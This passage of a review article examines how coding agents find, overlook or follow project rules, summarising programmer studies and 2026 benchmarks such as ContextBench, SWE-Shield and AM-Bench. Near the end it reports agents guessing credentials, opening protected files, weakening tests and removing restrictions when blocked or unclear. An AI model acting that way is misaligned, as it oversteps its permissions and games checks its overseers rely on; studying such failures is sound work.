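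Tan and colleagues ran iComment on Linux, Mozilla, Wine and the Apache web server. It extracted 1,832 rules from comments and found 60 places where the code and comment disagreed. The code was wrong in 33 of these. The comment was wrong in the other 27, usually a sign that someone had changed the code without updating the comment. By publication, developers had confirmed 12 of the bugs and seven of the bad comments.

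The iComment study shows that programmers on large, heavily used projects sometimes break rules that a colleague has written in the source. It doesn't show why, since a programmer who never saw a comment and one who misread it leave the same bug. It also gives no rate of violation, because iComment handled only a few kinds of rule and found only bugs that review and testing had missed.

Bad comments caused 27 of the disagreements iComment found between comments and code, or nearly half. This doesn't mean that nearly half of all comments are wrong, because iComment extracted far more rules than it found disagreements. But when an agent finds a rule in an odd place and existing code already breaks it, the agent should not assume that the comment is right. In the ledger example, it could check whether earlier corrections had added new rows.

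### Satisfaction of search

Finding one thing can also make a searcher less likely to find another. Radiologists call this satisfaction of search, a term William Tuddenham introduced in 1962. In *Satisfaction of Search in Diagnostic Radiology*, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1990) tested the idea by adding simulated lung nodules to chest X-rays, some of which already showed a different abnormality. Radiologists were worse at detecting the original abnormality when a nodule had been added.

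A repeat study only partly reproduced the effect. For *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015*, Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues had 20 radiologists read 64 digital chest images twice, once with an added nodule and once without. Half the images contained some other abnormality. The nodule did not affect how accurately the radiologists told those images from the rest, but it made them more reluctant to report a second abnormality, whether or not one was there. They spent as long looking as before, so they had not cut the search short. Berbaum and colleagues concluded that the effect had changed since the earlier studies but could not say why.

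Radiology research therefore doesn't prove that searchers stop after their first success. It is also only loosely comparable to work on code. A radiologist has the whole image in view, while an agent that has found one rule, such as one about rounding, may never open the file that contains the next. The 2015 result is closer to an agent that has a rule in its context and doesn't act on it. Direct studies of AI systems are needed to determine whether they stop early.

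### What carries over to coding agents

Agents and people look for code in much the same way. *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) recounts earlier research in which people follow identifiers, file names and calls between functions. Agents' keyword searches and language servers use the same cues, so a rule that none of these cues leads to is hard for both people and agents to find. Agents can also make guesses like the one about NCHNGE. They stop searching when they find a plausible local explanation, and the resulting code runs.

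A program's size is less of an excuse for an agent to read only part of it than for a person. At ten tokens a line, the whole program in Koenemann and Robertson's study comes to about 6,400 tokens, which an agent could read in one step. Even jEdit, at roughly 650,000 tokens before counting comments, would fit in the largest context windows. People read a fifth of a program because reading is slow and tiring, but an agent doesn't have that reason to read only a fifth of a small one.

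Human programmers benefit from remembering a project, though less than one might expect. A programmer who has worked on a billing system for months may recall that something is odd about the ledger, and even that vague memory is enough to tell them there is something to find out. An agent often starts with no memory of the project beyond what the scaffold loads. But in *Just-in-time-comprehension vs. the Full-coverage strategy*, Singer and Lethbridge followed one engineer at a telecommunications company for two years and found that for routine fixes he learned only the code he needed, and tended to forget it when he moved on. He read widely and consulted colleagues when adding a new feature. The tax correction in the ledger example would have looked to him like a routine fix.

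Colleagues help only when they are available. Hutton also interviewed 11 maintenance programmers and found that mentors were often unavailable, and that programmers distrusted outside information about a system even when they could get it. An agent can ask its user, but like a person, it must first suspect that it is missing something. A human programmer may also be corrected without asking, if a colleague overhears the plan and objects.

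Agents also run their code constantly, which Koenemann and Robertson's participants could not do. If Koenemann and Robertson were right that running the program would have exposed most of the missed interactions, an agent should catch most such mistakes by itself. It would not catch the extra write caused by NCHNGE or the change to the ledger, because both are silent errors.

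## Benchmarks that record what agents read

Koenemann and Robertson knew exactly what each of their programmers had read because they handed over the code one piece at a time. A coding agent's trajectory also records what the agent has read. In 2026 several research groups compared trajectories with lists of the code each task required.

### Scoring what an agent has read

A list of this kind is a gold context. To make one, researchers usually take a GitHub issue (a bug report or feature request) that developers have already resolved. They go back to the version of the project from just before the fix and mark the files and lines that someone would need in order to write it. If G is the gold context and A is what the agent retrieved, then

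recall = |A ∩ G| / |G|

precision = |A ∩ G| / |A|

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here |A ∩ G| is the amount of gold context that the agent retrieved. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, which is high only when both are high. Researchers can count context in files, lines, or blocks, which are whole functions and classes.

Suppose an annotator decides that the tax correction in the ledger example requires 24 lines of billing/models.py, 8 lines of billing/tax.py and all 8 lines of the migration. The agent opened models.py (120 lines, say), tax.py (60 lines) and the test file (70 lines). The scores here ignore the single line of the migration that its search printed. By file, the agent retrieved two of the three gold files, and two of the three files it retrieved are gold, so recall, precision and F1 are all 67%. By line, recall is 32/40, or 80%, precision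 is 32/250, or 13%, and F1 is 22%.

An agent can reach 80% recall and still miss the only line that mattered, because these formulas give every gold line the same weight. The recall figure alone doesn't show whether the agent missed a helper function or a binding rule.

### How much of the gold context agents find

*ContextBench*, published in February 2026, covers 1,136 issues from 66 projects in eight programming languages. The researchers took the issues from existing benchmarks, favouring those that few agents had solved or whose fixes were spread over distant files. For each issue, an annotator started from the correct patch and followed each changed line to the functions it calls, the classes it inherits from and the data it uses. The annotator then looked through the rest of the file and kept only the code the fix seemed to need, which the benchmark calls the gold context. This took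 about 40 minutes per issue, and the average gold context is about 460 lines in four files.

The researchers then gave GPT-5 the gold context, with no other access to the project, and let it try five times to write a patch. If at least one patch passed the project's tests, they considered the context sufficient, and a second annotator cut whatever looked redundant. If none passed, two more annotators started over, one after the other, and the three then agreed on a version.

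The table gives results for 500 of the issues. The baseline is Mini-SWE-agent, which has only a basic command line. Agentless uses embedding search, SWE-agent and OpenHands have their own commands for navigating files, and Prometheus searches a graph of the code. Before submitting its patch, each agent had to list the code it had used, and the scores are for that list.

| Scaffold and model | File recall | File precision | Line recall | Line precision | Issues solved |
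|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5 | 68.2% | 70.9% | 60.6% | 30.1% | 47.2% |
| Agentless, GPT-5 | 60.9% | 35.2% | 46.1% | 31.8% | 45.2% |
| SWE-agent, GPT-5 | 72.6% | 53.7% | 47.6% | 22.8% | 49.0% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 73.3% | 40.0% | 47.2% | 20.3% | 49.0% |
| Prometheus, GPT-5 | 71.7% | 33.6% | 58.4% | 19.5% | 51.2% |
| mini-SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.0% | 66.5% | 58.8% | 37.4% | 53.0% |
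| mini-SWE-agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.7% | 75.2% | 31.3% | 52.9% | 36.4% |
| mini-SWE-agent, Devstral 2 | 66.0% | 69.3% | 40.4% | 48.5% | 40.2% |

With GPT-5, none of the four elaborate scaffolds had higher line recall than plain shell commands. Three of them listed slightly more of the gold files but also many more irrelevant ones. Prometheus solved 20 more issues out of 500 than mini-SWE-agent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Changing the model made more difference than changing the scaffold.

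These models date from 2025. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (August 2026) has similar results for newer models. With only a command line, Kimi-K2.5 read 55% of the files the researchers counted as highly relevant, and Qwen3Coder-30B read 41%. Adding a natural-language search tool raised Qwen3Coder-30B's recall to 45% but lowered its precision from 94% to 89%.

An agent that finds half the relevant files at least has something to work from. Qin and Xie (2026), in *Agent Retrieval Bench*, published in July, counted how often agents found none. They built 345 cases from the development records of 25 projects, in four types of task:

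| Task | What the agent receives | Gold files | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| code2test | A summary of a code change | Existing tests related to the change | 106 |
| comment2context | A reviewer's comment and the file it is about | Other files needed to deal with the comment | 80 |
| trace2code | The output of a failing test | The source files that cause the failure | 101 |
| edit2ripple | One edit and its purpose | Other files that the change affects | 58 |

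In one comment2context case, a reviewer of Tokio, a Rust library, asked a developer to test one more situation. The agent receives the test file, and the gold file contains the code that the test exercises.

Qin and Xie also sorted the 287 cases from the first three tasks by how the request relates to the gold file. In 96 "semantic-direct" cases, the request contains words from the gold file's path or from names in its code. In 101 "causal-indirect" cases, the request describes a failure and the gold file contains the cause. In 67 "workflow-conventional" cases, the two are linked by a habit of software work, such as writing tests to go with each source file. In the other 23 cases, labeled "structural-indirect", the project's structure connects the two, for instance because they belong to the same module. Most cases fit more than one label, and these counts use the main one. The migration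 in the ledger example would probably be structural-indirect, the least common kind in the benchmark, because it creates the table that billing/models.py describes.

An agent running GPT-5.4-mini never touched a gold file in 35.2% of these 287 cases. Codex never touched one in 27.2% of the cases with GPT-5.4 and 29.3% with GPT-5.5. When the agents reached a gold file, they typically did so by their second or third step.

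These agents only had to select files, not fix anything, and on average they read or searched only three to seven times per case. An agent doing a real repair would probably read more, so the miss rate may be lower in practice. But an embedding search could find many of the missed files. It put a gold file among its top 20 results in about 61% of the cases where GPT-5.4 had touched none. However, its top 20 included no gold file in about 14% of the cases where GPT-5.4 did touch one.

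Embedding search on its own does badly on real issues and change requests. *CORE-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) tested embedding models, without agents, on three levels of search. On ordinary code search, where a query describes a snippet, Qwen3-Embedding-8B put 97% of the relevant pieces in its top 100 results. When the query was a real issue or change request, it found 48% of the pieces that developers had to edit and 42% of the code, tests and documents that help someone understand the change. Training the model on developers' past changes raised the last two figures to 66% and 61%.

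Developers rarely record the broader context, so the researchers took the code an agent opened while attempting the task and had language models vote on the relevance of each piece. The broader context can be far larger than the edit. One request for gRPC-Go, a networking library, was to avoid calling a certain function when address lookups are off. The edit involved two pieces of code, and the broader context contained 121.

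### The right file but not the right lines

A file-level score gives full credit for touching a file, even if the agent reads the wrong part of it. The median gold file in *Agent Retrieval Bench* has 515 lines. In the three tasks with line annotations, the relevant passage has a median length of 27 lines and takes up a median of 4.7% of its file.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Explore*, also from June, scored agents by line on 848 issues from 203 projects. For each issue, they collected at least two successful runs, by models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, and started the gold context with the lines that every run had read, rather than with the patch. A language model then added lines that only some runs had read but that seemed essential, and the researchers checked the result by hand. The average gold context has 1,578 lines in 4.3 files, while the average patch changes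 1.4 files.

The researchers asked each agent for the five most relevant regions of code. Claude Code, Codex and three other general-purpose agents, all running GPT-5.4, included 64–68% of the gold files but only 14–19% of the gold lines. Other models in the same plain scaffold also included a larger share of the files than of the lines. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest line recall, with 5% of the lines and 37% of the files.

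The line figures overstate the problem, because the gold context includes anything the successful runs had in common, whether or not the fix depended on it. The researchers tested this by giving a repair agent only the regions each explorer chose. On 150 issues, the agent solved 48% with Claude Code's regions, which contained 15% of the gold lines, and 60% with the complete gold context. It solved 59% with regions from CoSIL, a research tool that searches a graph of the code, which contained 79% of the gold lines. The lines Claude Code left out therefore made a difference of about 12 percentage points, much less than its low recall would lead one to expect.

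### Code that agents see but leave out

In the same paper as the scaffold results, *ContextBench* also compares the code each agent listed at the end with everything it had opened on the way. The measure is

drop = 1 − (gold context in the final list) / (gold context opened at any point)

The drop was 18% for GPT-5, 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 43% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44% for Devstral 2. If these figures apply to lines, the losses in the earlier table split roughly as follows. GPT-5 never opened about 26% of the gold lines, and it opened another 13% but left them off its list. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the shares are about 45% and 24%. By this estimate, both models lost more by not opening code than by leaving it off their lists.

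Newer models show the opposite pattern in security work. *VulContextBench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, September 2026) gave seven models a project and a code change that had introduced a security flaw. The models had to decide whether the change was dangerous and cite the code that supported their answer. The researchers had annotated 111 such changes by hand, starting from drafts by Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, two of the seven models tested.

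| Share of gold context | Opened | Cited |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 91% | 32% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 86% | 13% |

All seven models opened more of the gold context than they cited, by 37 to 73 percentage points. They may have opened so much because the changed lines gave them a good starting point and the task specified what sort of problem to look for.

One category of gold context in this benchmark is close to a constraint. It covers any definition, invariant (a condition that must always hold) or configuration that the changed code depends on elsewhere in the project. When the models also had to label each passage's role correctly, their average recall was more than three times as high for the flawed code as for these supporting passages.

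But citations don't reliably show what a model took into account, because an agent can use a passage without citing it, or consider one and leave it out to keep a report short. Experiments that give an agent a rule and then check its code are a better test of whether agents ignore what they have read.

### Stopping too soon

Berbaum's studies of radiologists left open whether AI systems stop searching once they have found something. One of the runs that *ContextBench* describes in detail looks like a case of this. OpenHands had to fix a bug that made Django, a Python web framework, ignore the time zone settings of individual databases. The agent searched for an SQL function that only MySQL uses, so its results led only to the MySQL code. A directory listing had already shown folders for SQLite and Oracle, whose code had the same bug. Because MySQL wasn't available, the agent reproduced the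 bug in SQLite, but it then fixed only the MySQL code.

Qin and Xie collected more systematic evidence in a small pilot. They gave Codex with GPT-5.5 the same 45 cases six times, each time with different files already in its context. The agent could make up to 16 tool calls and then had to choose at most three files.

| Starting files | Cases in which the agent saw a gold file | Average tool calls | F1 of final choice |
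|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 3.7 | 32% |
| Random files, none of them gold | 33 | 8.5 | 34% |
| From a keyword search | 36 | 6.2 | 40% |
| From an embedding search | 34 | 5.5 | 37% |
| From embeddings and a repository map | 36 | 5.4 | 40% |
| The gold files | 45 | 4.2 | 63% |

Without starting files, the agent used fewer than four of its 16 calls on average, and in 22 cases it stopped before seeing any gold file. When it started with random files, which should have been useless to it, it made more than twice as many calls and saw a gold file in ten more cases. The most likely explanation is that it kept looking because the files it had were plainly wrong. If so, the agent without starting files could have found many of the files it missed if it had kept looking.

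The agent ran only once per case and condition, so the smaller differences in the table mean little. The extra searching hardly improved the agent's final choice of files. Even when the gold files were in its context from the start, its F1 was only 63%.

An agent might instead use its search scores to decide when to stop, assuming that a low top score means nothing is left to find. Qin and Xie tested this idea on three search methods without an agent. For each method, they set a score below which it would return no files. They used 50 issues whose cause lay outside the project, such as a crash reported to the testing tool pytest that came from Python itself. One embedding model correctly returned nothing for 94% of these issues, but it also returned nothing for 62% of the 345 ordinary cases. All three methods did worse overall with a threshold than without one.

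### What a gold context can leave out

A rule that no test enforces may be missing from the gold context, in which case an agent can ignore it and still get a perfect score. This is an inference from how researchers build these benchmarks, none of which measures how often it happens.

If ContextBench included the ledger task, with a correct patch that adds 37 new rows, an annotator following the patch's dependencies would reach the LedgerEntry class and the rounding code. The annotator might never reach the SQL migration, since no Python file imports it. Given only that code, GPT-5 might well write an UPDATE instead of adding rows. The totals would be right and the tests would pass, so the context would count as sufficient even though GPT-5's patch broke the rule. A more careful annotator might include the migration, but the second annotator's job is to cut what the fix doesn't need, and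 the migration's comment defines nothing that the code uses. An agent that never opened the migration could then have a recall of 100%.

Another difficulty is that mini-SWE-agent's prompt for the final list told the model not to include test code, documentation or comments. A comment inside a listed function would still count, because the model listed ranges of lines, but an agent that found a rule in a separate document would have had to leave it out.

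*ContextBench* checks whether the gold context depends on which correct patch the annotators started from. For 82 issues, the researchers derived gold contexts from different patches that passed the tests, and the contexts were about 95% alike. This suggests that the choice of patch has little effect, but all the patches had to pass the same tests, so the check can't detect a rule that the tests don't cover.

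The gold in SWE-Explore has a similar weakness, since a run counts as successful if its patch passes the tests. If every successful run missed a rule, the rule is almost certainly missing from the gold too. In the comment2context task of *Agent Retrieval Bench*, the reviewer's comment may itself express a rule that no test covers. But the gold files are files the developer changed in response, so they would not include a document that states the rule but needed no change.

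Li and colleagues used no tests. To check their gold context, they asked GPT-5.5 to identify the security flaw. It succeeded 27% of the time with the code change alone and 75% with the gold context added. This method can capture an unwritten or untested requirement, but only where someone has already discovered the flaw and published a fix.

Familiar projects may also make agents look better than they would on unfamiliar code, such as a company's private billing system. ContextBench, SWE-Explore and much of CORE-Bench use well-known public projects from the SWE-bench family of benchmarks, and models may remember these projects from training. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (September 2026) disguised such projects without changing what the code does. The share of issues that agents solved then fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, and more than 80% of their extra actions went into exploring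 the project and locating the right code.

An agent can also miss part of the gold context and still write a correct patch. It may correctly guess what an unread function does, as the programmers in Koenemann and Robertson's study did with simple utilities, or it may learn the same fact from another file. Qin and Xie state that their results don't show that missing a file causes a repair to fail. They also state that some useful files may lack a label.

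The best evidence that missing context causes failures comes from SWE-Explore, where the researchers gave a repair agent only part of the gold context and let it read nothing else. On the easier of two sets of 150 issues, the agent's success rate stayed low when it had half of the gold regions or fewer, and rose sharply when it had three-quarters. Once it had that much, adding random code made little difference.

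Leaving a single method unread can also cause an error. In another ContextBench run, Prometheus was working on Requests, a Python library for web connections. It read the methods that get and set entries in a dictionary class but not the one that creates the dictionary, and then passed that unread method a kind of input the method couldn't accept. The patch failed 26 tests, so this error was visible, unlike the one in the ledger.

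## Experiments on whether agents look for rules or notice a gap

A gold context built from a passing patch can omit a rule that no test checks. To test whether agents discover such rules, an experimenter has to know in advance which file contains the rule, then check whether the agent opens that file or asks about the rule. Yang, He and Zhou (July 2026) did this in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, using rules that open-source projects have written for contributions made with AI.

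### Contribution policies that agents don't open

Yang and colleagues collected 455 of these rules from 102 communities and tested four kinds: bans on AI contributions, requirements to disclose that an AI helped, requirements to run certain checks before submitting, and requirements to leave a step such as opening the pull request (the formal proposal of a change) to a human. The rules are usually in a contributing guide, a pull-request template, a rules file or a separate policy file, and a project may spread them over several of these. In llama.cpp, for instance, the scaffold loads an AGENTS.md that covers bans and human steps, but the rules on disclosure and checks are in the contributing guide and the pull-request template.

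The experiment used 106 real issues from 49 projects. Each agent received an issue and the project as it stood before the fix, with the policy text already in place, and had to write the commits and description for a pull request. The researchers registered the prompts, the judging questions and the analysis plan before the main runs. They tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro in OpenCode, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.5 in Codex, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code.

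In the first arm, the agents worked on the untouched project without a reminder. They opened the file with the relevant rule in 12 of 347 runs (3.5%), excluding 19 issues whose rule was in a file the scaffold loads automatically. The researchers counted 248 violations in this arm, and in 242 of them the agent had never opened the policy.

A human newcomer would expect to find these rules in CONTRIBUTING.md, which appears in any listing of the project's top folder. But a contribution policy has nothing to do with the bug, so a search for the bug's terms won't lead to it. The 3.5% is therefore evidence that these agents rarely go looking for rules, and much weaker evidence about how often they come across one while reading code. In the ledger example, the agent's searches did turn up the old migration.

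Agents can also comply with a policy they haven't read. In the same scaffold, GPT-5.5 ran the required checks in 23 of 25 unaided runs, and GPT-5.3-Codex ran them in one of 25. The four agents opened a policy only 12 times in total, so most of this difference must come from the models' habits.

A second arm added one sentence to AGENTS.md: "AI-assisted contributions must comply with this repository's AI contribution policy." Agents could see from this sentence that a policy existed, but not what it required.

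| Agent | Disclosed AI use, unaided | Disclosed, with reminder | Ran required checks, unaided | Ran checks, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, OpenCode | 7 of 30 | 4 of 29 | 14 of 26 | 12 of 25 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, Codex | 5 of 30 | 9 of 29 | 1 of 25 | 2 of 25 |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 12 of 30 | 18 of 30 | 23 of 25 | 21 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 11 of 30 | 11 of 30 | 11 of 26 | 12 of 26 |

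The reminder may have raised disclosure for the two Codex agents. It had no visible effect on disclosure for the other two, or on the required checks. In projects that ban AI contributions, no agent declined the work unaided, and one run in 117 did after the reminder. The paper's introduction attributes disclosure rates of 77–97% and check rates of 90–100% to reminders, quotations and feedback as a group, but its results show that those figures come from experimental arms in which the agent received the clause itself.

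Yang and colleagues don't report how often the reminder led agents to open the policy. The agents may not have opened it, or they may have opened it and carried on anyway, which would not be a failure of discovery.

### Files that depend on the change

When one file uses a function from another, the function's name links them, and one keyword search will usually find the link. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether agents follow such links.

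The researchers built 7,427 small tasks from 115 Python projects. In the code-generation tasks, the agent fills in the missing body of a function, sometimes using code in other files. In the file-management tasks, it deletes a named file, finds and deletes a file that doesn't belong in its folder, or moves a function to another file and repairs whatever used it. In the remaining tasks, it runs or tests a function. For each task, they listed the files that the agent needed to read, and Gemini 3 Flash compared the list with the agent's log. Its verdicts matched those of human annotators in 96.5% of 200 sampled runs.

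The study ran GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-30B in three open-source scaffolds. The table shows how often the judge marked a run as a reading failure.

| Task | GPT-5, smolagents | GPT-5, OpenHands | GPT-5, Agno | Range over all nine combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete a function using other files | 65% | 70% | 81% | 65–100% |
| Find and delete a stray file | 2% | 16% | 18% | 2–100% |
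| Move a function to a new file | 88% | 62% | 92% | 62–100% |
| Move a function to an existing file | 76% | 78% | 94% | 56–94% |
| Run a function | 31% | 54% | 99% | 31–100% |
| Test a function | 71% | 69% | 96% | 69–97% |

Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reading failures in 18.5% of file management runs, compared with 39–67.5% for the other combinations. It failed in 73.5% of tasks that involved running or testing a function.

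These rates overstate how often agents read too little, because the judge also marked a run as a failure if the agent read a file that was not on the list. Do and colleagues don't give separate figures for the two kinds of failure. After inspecting runs by hand, they report that agents tend to act before they have read the code they depend on. In one run, Gemini 2.5 Flash in Agno had to move the function `null_stemmer` within sumy, a Python library, and update whatever depended on it. Of the five files that mattered, the agent read the two named in the request and edited them without opening the other three, which were two summariser modules and a test file. A search for "null_stemmer" should have led to all three.

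The stray-file task is harder to explain by a lack of reading. The researchers placed a file from another project in a folder where its imports no longer worked, and the agent had to identify it. According to Do and colleagues, agents skip checking the imports and delete the wrong file. Yet GPT-5 in smolagents had a reading failure in only 2% of these runs and deleted something it should have kept in 92%. It had evidently opened the right files and drawn the wrong conclusion from them. Qwen3-Coder-30B in OpenHands had a reading failure in every run but made a wrong deletion in only 26%.

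Many of the errors in this benchmark would also show up quickly. If an agent moves a function and leaves an old import in another file, the program stops with an error the next time it loads that file. The agent can then fix the import even if it hadn't read the file earlier.

### Asking about what the request leaves out

In another group of experiments, researchers remove a fact the agent needs and record whether it asks for the fact, guesses or searches. The agent's behavior depends heavily on whether the removal leaves a visible gap in the request. In the ledger example, a missing tax rate would have left such a gap, but the missing append-only rule did not.

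Huang, Li and colleagues (October 2026) compared these cases directly in *AM-Bench*. They adapted 48 command-line tasks, such as setting folder permissions or writing a report from access logs, and wrote seven versions of each. One version was complete, and the other six left out or blurred the goal, the context (such as which inputs to use) or a constraint. Five models (DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, and GLM-5.3) each worked in four scaffolds, for 20,160 runs in total.

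| Missing from the task | Agent asked | Task completed | Constraints kept | Completed with constraints kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal | 31.8% | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context | 15.6% | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraint | 4.9% | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Agents were more than six times as likely to ask about a missing goal as about a missing constraint. Without the constraint, they completed the task as often as with full information, because they did not need it to finish.

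The 4.7% in the table is how often agents checked for a restriction that nobody had mentioned. Huang and colleagues had given the agents tools that could reach protected data, and in this version the request no longer prohibited access to it. Unlike the agent in the ledger example, these agents could not have found the rule by reading more, so the figure does not measure carelessness. They failed to check about 95% of the time, but some of that is reasonable because an agent that checked before every action would be tiresome to work with.

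When the task included a restriction but left its scope unclear, agents asked in 5.8% of runs, hardly more than before, but surprisingly they kept to the constraints in 46.6%. This vague hint worked better than Yang and colleagues' reminder, perhaps because it indicated what kind of thing to avoid, while the reminder indicated only that a policy existed somewhere.

Agents usually didn't ask a question even when the gap was visible. When the goal was missing, they asked none in more than two-thirds of runs. In 112 of 141 such runs with GLM-5.3 in Codex, the agent broke no constraint but left the task unfinished, and in 57 of those 112 it never asked for anything. When context was missing, agents seem to have searched instead of asking. They used an average of 166,000 tokens per run, compared with 107,000 when nothing was missing, and completed far fewer tasks.

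Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped. They replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the same agent's average on the complete task. This raised success from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when a constraint was missing. The runs that asked about a missing constraint would have succeeded about 65% of the time. The estimate assumes that the user's answer restores all the missing information, but it suggests that asking about a missing constraint works well and that agents seldom do it.

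How often agents asked depended heavily on the scaffold. Averaged over the six incomplete versions, agents in NullClaw asked in 26.6% of runs, compared with 8.5–10.7% in the other three scaffolds. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 25.7% of the runs with a missing constraint when it ran in NullClaw and in none when it ran in OpenClaw, so the model alone does not explain why it never asked in OpenClaw. GPT-5.6 Luna, however, asked in at most 2.1% of these runs in any scaffold.

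Several other benchmarks test whether agents ask questions, but in ways that favour visible gaps. *ClarEval* (2026) uses a system prompt that tells the agent to ask when an instruction is ambiguous, which removes much of the need for the agent to think of asking. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), annotators remove or obscure three to five pieces of information per task, and a simulated human supplies one only if the agent's question targets it directly. This rule stops an agent from getting answers by asking broad questions, but such questions would help most when an agent doesn't know what it is missing. If asked "is there anything I should know about this table?", a colleague might well mention that it is append-only, while the simulated human would probably reveal nothing.

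For a question to help, the user also has to know the answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of 700 underspecified software tasks, considers a question good if it concerns something that affects the result and a typical user can answer it. The developer who requested the tax correction may never have opened the migration either. In that case, the agent would have done better to read the file than to ask.

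Agents can sometimes fill a gap by looking around. *LHAW* (2026) removes information from the prompts of long tasks, and it had to account for agents that recover the information from the environment, for instance by listing a folder. It also reports that agents cut corners and removed restrictions when the request was unclear. Even an agent that notices something is wrong may not ask about it. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) deliberately put faults and access restrictions in the way of software repairs, and in some runs the agent tried to guess credentials, open protected files or weaken the tests.

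### Optional documents and skills

Agents do read documentation in ordinary work. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, an observational study from August 2026, found that they write documentation 0.87 times as often as they consult it, and that reading it mostly leads to more reading and reasoning. So it is more likely that agents didn't open the contribution policies because nothing in the task pointed there than because they avoid documents in general.

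Agent skills are a useful comparison because the context always includes a pointer to the document. A skill is a file with instructions for one kind of task. The scaffold puts its name and a short description in the context, and the model uses these to decide whether to open the file. *Agent Skill Evolution* (October 2026) reports that Qwen 3.5-27B opened the skill in 89% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 88%. A description already in the context is a strong cue, and the policy files had none. The tasks and models also differ from those in the policy experiment, so the gap between 3.5% and nearly 90% has more than one cause.

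Adding a rule to a skill still had less effect when the model had to choose whether to open the skill. The researchers added a rule to each skill and measured how much more often agents then did what it required. Averaged over four agents, the increase was 23 percentage points when the whole skill was in the prompt and 12 points when the agent had to open it. Sonnet 4.5 gained 19 points either way, but the three open models kept only about 38% of their gain when they had to open the skill.

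The description also has to make clear what the skill is for. *Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier studies. In one, 64 of 600 skills had descriptions that didn't lead the agent to open them. In the other, hiding the bodies of 80,000 skills from the software that chooses among them lowered its accuracy by 37–44 percentage points. Names and descriptions evidently leave out much of what makes a skill relevant. If the append-only rule were one line in a skill described as "helpers for the billing module", an agent correcting tax might open it, but an agent cleaning up old database rows might not.

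The risk of missing a document also grows with the number a job requires. Lee and colleagues calculate that an agent with an independent 60% chance of opening each of four relevant skills opens all four only 13% of the time.

Lee and colleagues registered an experiment in November 2026 that should give firmer numbers. It will use 20,400 runs with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol in four scaffolds, varying how detailed the skill descriptions are, how many other skills are available and how strongly the agent is told to use them. One part puts a sentence that contradicts the task in five places, including a code comment, a project document and the prompt itself. For the comment and the document, the researchers will record whether the agent read the sentence before it chose a skill. They had not published any results when they registered the plan.

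## Experiments that give the agent the rule

Researchers have tested in several ways whether agents follow a rule once they are given it. Supplying the rule nearly always helps, but agents that have it still break it, in some experiments more often than not, so not having read a rule can't be the only reason agents break it.

### Constraints taken from code review

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, measured how often agents broke rules they hadn't received, then supplied the rules and measured again. Their benchmark, SWE-Shield, released in April 2026, takes its rules from code review, in which developers comment on a proposed change before accepting it.

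One example is a Django bug that returned duplicate database results. A developer fixed it by adding distinct(), which removes duplicate rows. The fix passed the tests and the project accepted it, but developers later reverted it because distinct() didn't handle the duplicates correctly on PostgreSQL. The issue stayed open for nearly ten years, until reviewers compared three solutions and chose Exists() instead. When the researchers gave the same issue to Live-SWE-agent, running Gemini 3 Pro, it used distinct() and passed every test in the benchmark.

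A language model collected constraints like this one from review threads. It read six comments at a time, extracted each suggestion with its reason, and checked whether the final version of the change had adopted it. It then merged suggestions about the same design problem into one constraint and recorded when the constraint applies. This produced 10,885 constraints. Software matched some of them to issues, and annotators checked the matches and kept 1,787, covering 495 issues in six projects.

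Three language models voted on whether each patch satisfied or violated the constraints for its issue. The first three rows of the table cover issues from SWE-bench Verified, and the last four cover harder issues from SWE-bench Pro.

| Agent and model | Passed tests | Satisfied all applicable constraints | Violated at least one | No constraint applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lingxi, Kimi-K2 | 70% | 33% | 43% | 24% |
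| Sonar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74% | 39% | 37% | 24% |
| Live-SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 43% | 36% | 21% |
| SWE-agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13% | 42% | 40% | 19% |
| SWE-agent, Kimi-K2 | 18% | 41% | 43% | 16% |
| SWE-agent, GPT-5 | 30% | 39% | 41% | 20% |
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43% | 50% | 37% | 13% |

In six of the seven rows, 35–45% of the patches that passed the tests satisfied all their constraints. In the seventh, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 53% did. These figures slightly understate compliance because they count a patch as non-compliant if no constraint applied to it. Among all patches with at least one applicable constraint, including those that failed the tests, 43–57% complied fully. Whether a patch passed the tests barely predicted whether it complied.

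Then the researchers gave each agent the constraints for its issue and told it to revise its finished patch. The share of patches with a violation fell from 37.15% to 30.80% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the largest drop they report, and from 39.92% to 35.27% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. No agent got below 30%, and every model except GPT-5 passed fewer tests after the revision. In one example, the constraint was to reuse the project's existing min and max functions. The agent recognised this, but its revised patch still fell back on its own version in some cases.

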